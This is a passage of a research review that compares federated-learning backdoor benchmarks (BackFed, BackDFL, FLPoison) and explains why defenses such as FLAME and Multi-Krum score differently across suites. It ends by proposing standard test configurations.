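| Start | Trained model, then 300 rounds with FLAME on | Trained model |
| Batch-normalization statistics | Handling not described | Kept out of the defense |
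| ASR | Average of the last 30 attack rounds | End of the window, five seeds |
| Malicious updates that FLAME admitted | 88.5% | 21.8% |

The larger number of attackers probably doesn't explain the difference. Without a defense, Lian and colleagues' attack was the stronger of the two, at 87.0% compared with 58.2%, although it used far fewer updates. The biggest difference is in how well the filter worked.

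FLAME's results differ between BackFed and Lian and colleagues' study even for malicious updates that arrive alone in their round, so having several attackers in a round can't be the main cause. In BackFed's set-up, about 41% of malicious updates arrive alone. FLAME caught 11.5% of all malicious updates, so even if every one it caught had arrived alone, it missed at least 72% of the lone ones. In Lian and colleagues' set-up, about 75% arrive alone and FLAME missed 21.8% of all malicious updates, so it missed at most 29% of the lone ones.

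FLAME's errors in BackFed also explain how it could do worse than no defense. The published precision and recall imply that, in rounds with an attacker, FLAME removed on average about 4.2 of the ten updates. Nearly all of those removed were honest, so the malicious share of the updates being averaged rose from 15% to 23%.

The poisoned fraction and the attackers' extra epochs don't look like the cause either. In their MNIST experiment, Lian and colleagues poisoned 20 images per batch, as in BackFed, and trained attackers for two epochs, the same as other clients. FLAME still admitted 19.6% of the malicious updates, close to its 21.8% on CIFAR-10. This evidence is only suggestive, because the dataset and network also changed.

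That leaves the code and the honest clients' training. Dao and colleagues themselves warn that FLAME's clustering step is sensitive to its settings and may flag honest clients when it is poorly tuned. Another possibility is what the code compares. Zhang and colleagues describe FLAME as clustering the updates by angle, whereas Dao and colleagues say only that it filters in the parameter space, which could mean whole models. For short updates from a shared model of length L, the cosine distance between two whole models is roughly

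‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² / (2L²)

if the updates are at right angles to the shared model. This is a measure of distance between updates, so length matters. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Any two of them are 1.41 apart. A malicious update of length 0.2 in yet another direction is only 1.02 from each of them, and the filter would treat it as the most central client in the round. Comparing the angles of the updates would give it no such advantage. An attacker who trains with a low learning rate could produce exactly this pattern, but the BackFed paper leaves the learning rates to its code, so this remains a guess.

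Batch normalization could have a similar effect. When Lian and colleagues' first program passed the running statistics through the defense, all their FLAME runs with ResNet-18 broke down. Bouchiha and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which keeps no running statistics.

Local training is worth testing separately because BackDFL contains direct evidence about it. Bouchiha and colleagues varied the number of local epochs and the batch size independently, using the A3FL attack on traffic-sign data. Sorting their results by the number of training steps puts both series in a single order.

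| Local epochs | Batch size | Steps relative to the default | Highest ASR under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.2 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 0.5 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 48 | 0.67 | 32.3% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 47.8% |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 51.3% |

Doubling the number of local training steps had almost the same effect whether it came from more epochs or smaller batches. More local training lets honest clients' updates drift further apart, which would make a malicious update harder to detect. On the smartphone motion data, however, FLAME's ASR stayed between 22% and 29% regardless of the number of epochs or the batch size, so the relation isn't general.

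One experiment would separate the effect of the code from other causes. A tester saves the ten updates from each round of a BackFed run and gives the same files to both versions of FLAME. A ResNet-18 update takes about 45 megabytes, so 30 rounds fit in 14 gigabytes, and the comparison itself requires no training. If the two versions remove different clients, the code explains at least part of the gap. If they remove the same clients, the cause lies in the updates, and the next run should raise the number of attackers in Lian and colleagues' set-up from four to ten and change nothing else. The malicious share could still matter indirectly, because attackers hardly have to change a model that already contains the backdoor, and their updates then look more ordinary.

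BackDFL reports a final ASR of 11% to 12% on MNIST under FLAME, with 15% to 25% of clients malicious. This result adds little to the dispute because MNIST is easier, the attack is different and there is no server. The ASR may also come from test images that already belong to the target class rather than from a backdoor. Lian and colleagues exclude those images from the test and measured only 0.12% under FLAME on MNIST.

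### Multi-Krum: similar scores, different reasons

Multi-Krum's results in the comparison table are more consistent, all between 8% and 21% except the one for IBA. Part of this agreement is coincidence. Multi-Krum missed about 50 malicious updates in BackFed and about four in Lian and colleagues' runs, yet ASR was similar, at 12.2% and 9.4%. Each missed update in Lian and colleagues' runs presumably had a larger effect, because the attacker trained for three times as many local epochs as the honest clients.

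The two studies also gave Multi-Krum different information. Dao and colleagues gave it the true number of malicious updates in every round. Lian and colleagues always set that number to two, which is generous when a round contains only 0.4 malicious updates on average. In their set-up, about one in 360 rounds includes three or more attackers. With ten malicious clients, 6% of rounds do. Running Multi-Krum twice on the same ten-attacker sequence, once with the true number and once with a fixed two, would show how much of BackFed's result depends on the extra information.

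Skewed data is the larger risk. In BackDFL, A3FL's ASR against Multi-Krum on traffic signs was 4.9% when clients had IID data and 85.1% when they didn't. For FLAME, the same change raised ASR from 4.7% to 36.4%. In FLPoison, Multi-Krum's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was almost the same on IID data (8.3%) as on skewed data (8.2%), but on MNIST it rose from 19.0% to 54.6%. A single CIFAR-10 result is therefore a poor guide to how Multi-Krum performs on other datasets. Finding out whether decentralization contributes to its failure on traffic signs would require repeating both BackDFL runs with a server.

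### What holds across suites

The best-supported finding is that no tested defense reliably stops IBA on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, IBA's attack success rate was 100% under every filter and every aggregation rule except RLR, where it was 60.8%. In BackDFL, it exceeded 67% under all 13 defenses. FLPoison includes neither IBA nor A3FL, which is one reason its conclusions about Krum and Multi-Krum are more favorable.

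On traffic signs with IID data, however, Bouchiha and colleagues found that six defenses held IBA's ASR to 10% or less, with Multi-Krum at 4.6%. They attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's classes, which are easier to confuse. This explanation fits the high ASR that optimized triggers can reach on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning.

Norm clipping on its own does little against most unscaled poison. On CIFAR-10 in BackFed, it changed ASR by less than ten points for four of the five attacks, though it cut the distributed trigger's ASR from 37.8% to 9.5%. In FLPoison, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed above 50% under clipping, with either training algorithm and with or without skew. In Lian and colleagues' test, adding a tolerable amount of noise still left ASR at 71.5%. Averaging rules based on medians or trimming fail against unscaled poison in FLPoison and BackFed, but BackDFL's trimmed mean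 did quite well against Neurotoxin. BackDFL's attack window is much shorter, and each client gives half the weight to its own model, so poison from neighbors enters more slowly.

In BackDFL, skewed data helped attackers on average, with the mean attack success rate rising from 57% to 74% for IBA and from 22% to 35% for Neurotoxin. In FLPoison, every defense did worse against untargeted attacks when the data were skewed. Zhang and colleagues found that skew had no consistent effect across backdoor attacks.

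### What depends on one suite's defaults

The same defense can work with a central server and fail without one. Against Neurotoxin on motion data, a similarity-based filter called SPP kept ASR at around 20% with a server, but ASR came close to 100% without one. Without a server, each client has access only to its neighbors' models, and once those are contaminated, malicious updates no longer look unusual. The shape of the network also matters. With no defense, peak ASR ranged from 65.3% in a large regular network to 97.8% in a ring. Trimmed mean removed the backdoor at once on five of six network shapes but left ASR at 43.9% on the sixth.

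FLPoison varies the malicious share from 10% to 48% of 50 clients but tests nothing between 20% and 48%. Over the full range, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% for Krum, about 20% for FLAME and about 1% for FLTrust. At 48%, 24 clients are malicious, one more than Krum's guarantee allows. Because of the gap in the tested shares, the results can't show whether Krum deteriorated gradually or broke down near that limit.

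The suites also disagree on how much time a defense adds. In FLPoison, FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging and Krum at least 15 times as long. In BackFed, the ratios were 1.7 for FoolsGold and 1.3 for Krum. BackFed's median was slightly faster than its average, which suggests that a fixed overhead makes up most of its measured times. FLPoison's ratios divide by the time of a bare average of small LeNet updates, which is tiny. Seconds per round, reported with the number of clients and the size of the model, would be easier to interpret than either ratio.

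Some results are also missing because of a suite's default settings or threat model. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison because its settings didn't suit the dataset, while Abacha and colleagues trained a model to 86% accuracy with it. FLTrust, the best defense against untargeted attacks in FLPoison, doesn't appear in the results of BackFed or BackDFL, whose threat models give the server or clients no clean data. These choices affect any count of how often a defense ranks first across suites.

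### Should there be one standard configuration?

The field already has part of a standard configuration. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 became common because researchers copied earlier papers, and nobody showed that it was a good choice. Fixing the remaining settings would let readers compare results across papers and let a team with a new defense run only its own method. It would also expose faulty code. If every suite reported FLAME in the same configuration, a gap between 84% and 28% would suggest a problem in the implementations.

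Defenses risk working only at a benchmark's default settings, and ABALANCE shows how this can happen. At BackDFL's default batch size of 32, it held A3FL's ASR to 7.4% on traffic signs. At a batch size of 16, ASR was 57.6%, almost the same as the 61.2% without a defense. Nothing indicates that Bouchiha and colleagues deliberately tuned the method to the default batch size. But developers watch how their method performs at the default, and they tend to stop changing it once it works.

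*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a precedent from non-federated training, put eight attacks and nine defenses into one code base and evaluated about 8,000 attack-defense pairs. It standardized the code and metrics but varied the difficulty, using four datasets, five networks and five proportions of poisoned data, so a defense tuned to one proportion would also be tested at four others.

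This grid can't be copied directly to federated learning, where the amount of poison is not one setting but depends on five: the malicious share, sampling, attack window, poisoned fraction and local training. Skew and the choice of dataset add two more. With three values for each of the seven settings, a single pair of attack and defense has 2,187 configurations. Changing one setting at a time from a common reference needs only 15, or 75 runs with five seeds. This misses interactions, such as a filter that fails only when long local training and strong skew occur together, so the test should also include a few configurations with all settings changed at random.

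A reasonable compromise is to use the reference configuration to check code and compare results with older papers, and to judge defenses by their results on the variations. The maintainers of a suite could publish the allowed ranges in advance and draw the values after a team has submitted its defense. They would need at least two reference configurations, because a test with 20 organizations that all take part is weak evidence of how a defense would perform with a million phones. The paper's main table should report the worst result among the variations next to the reference result.
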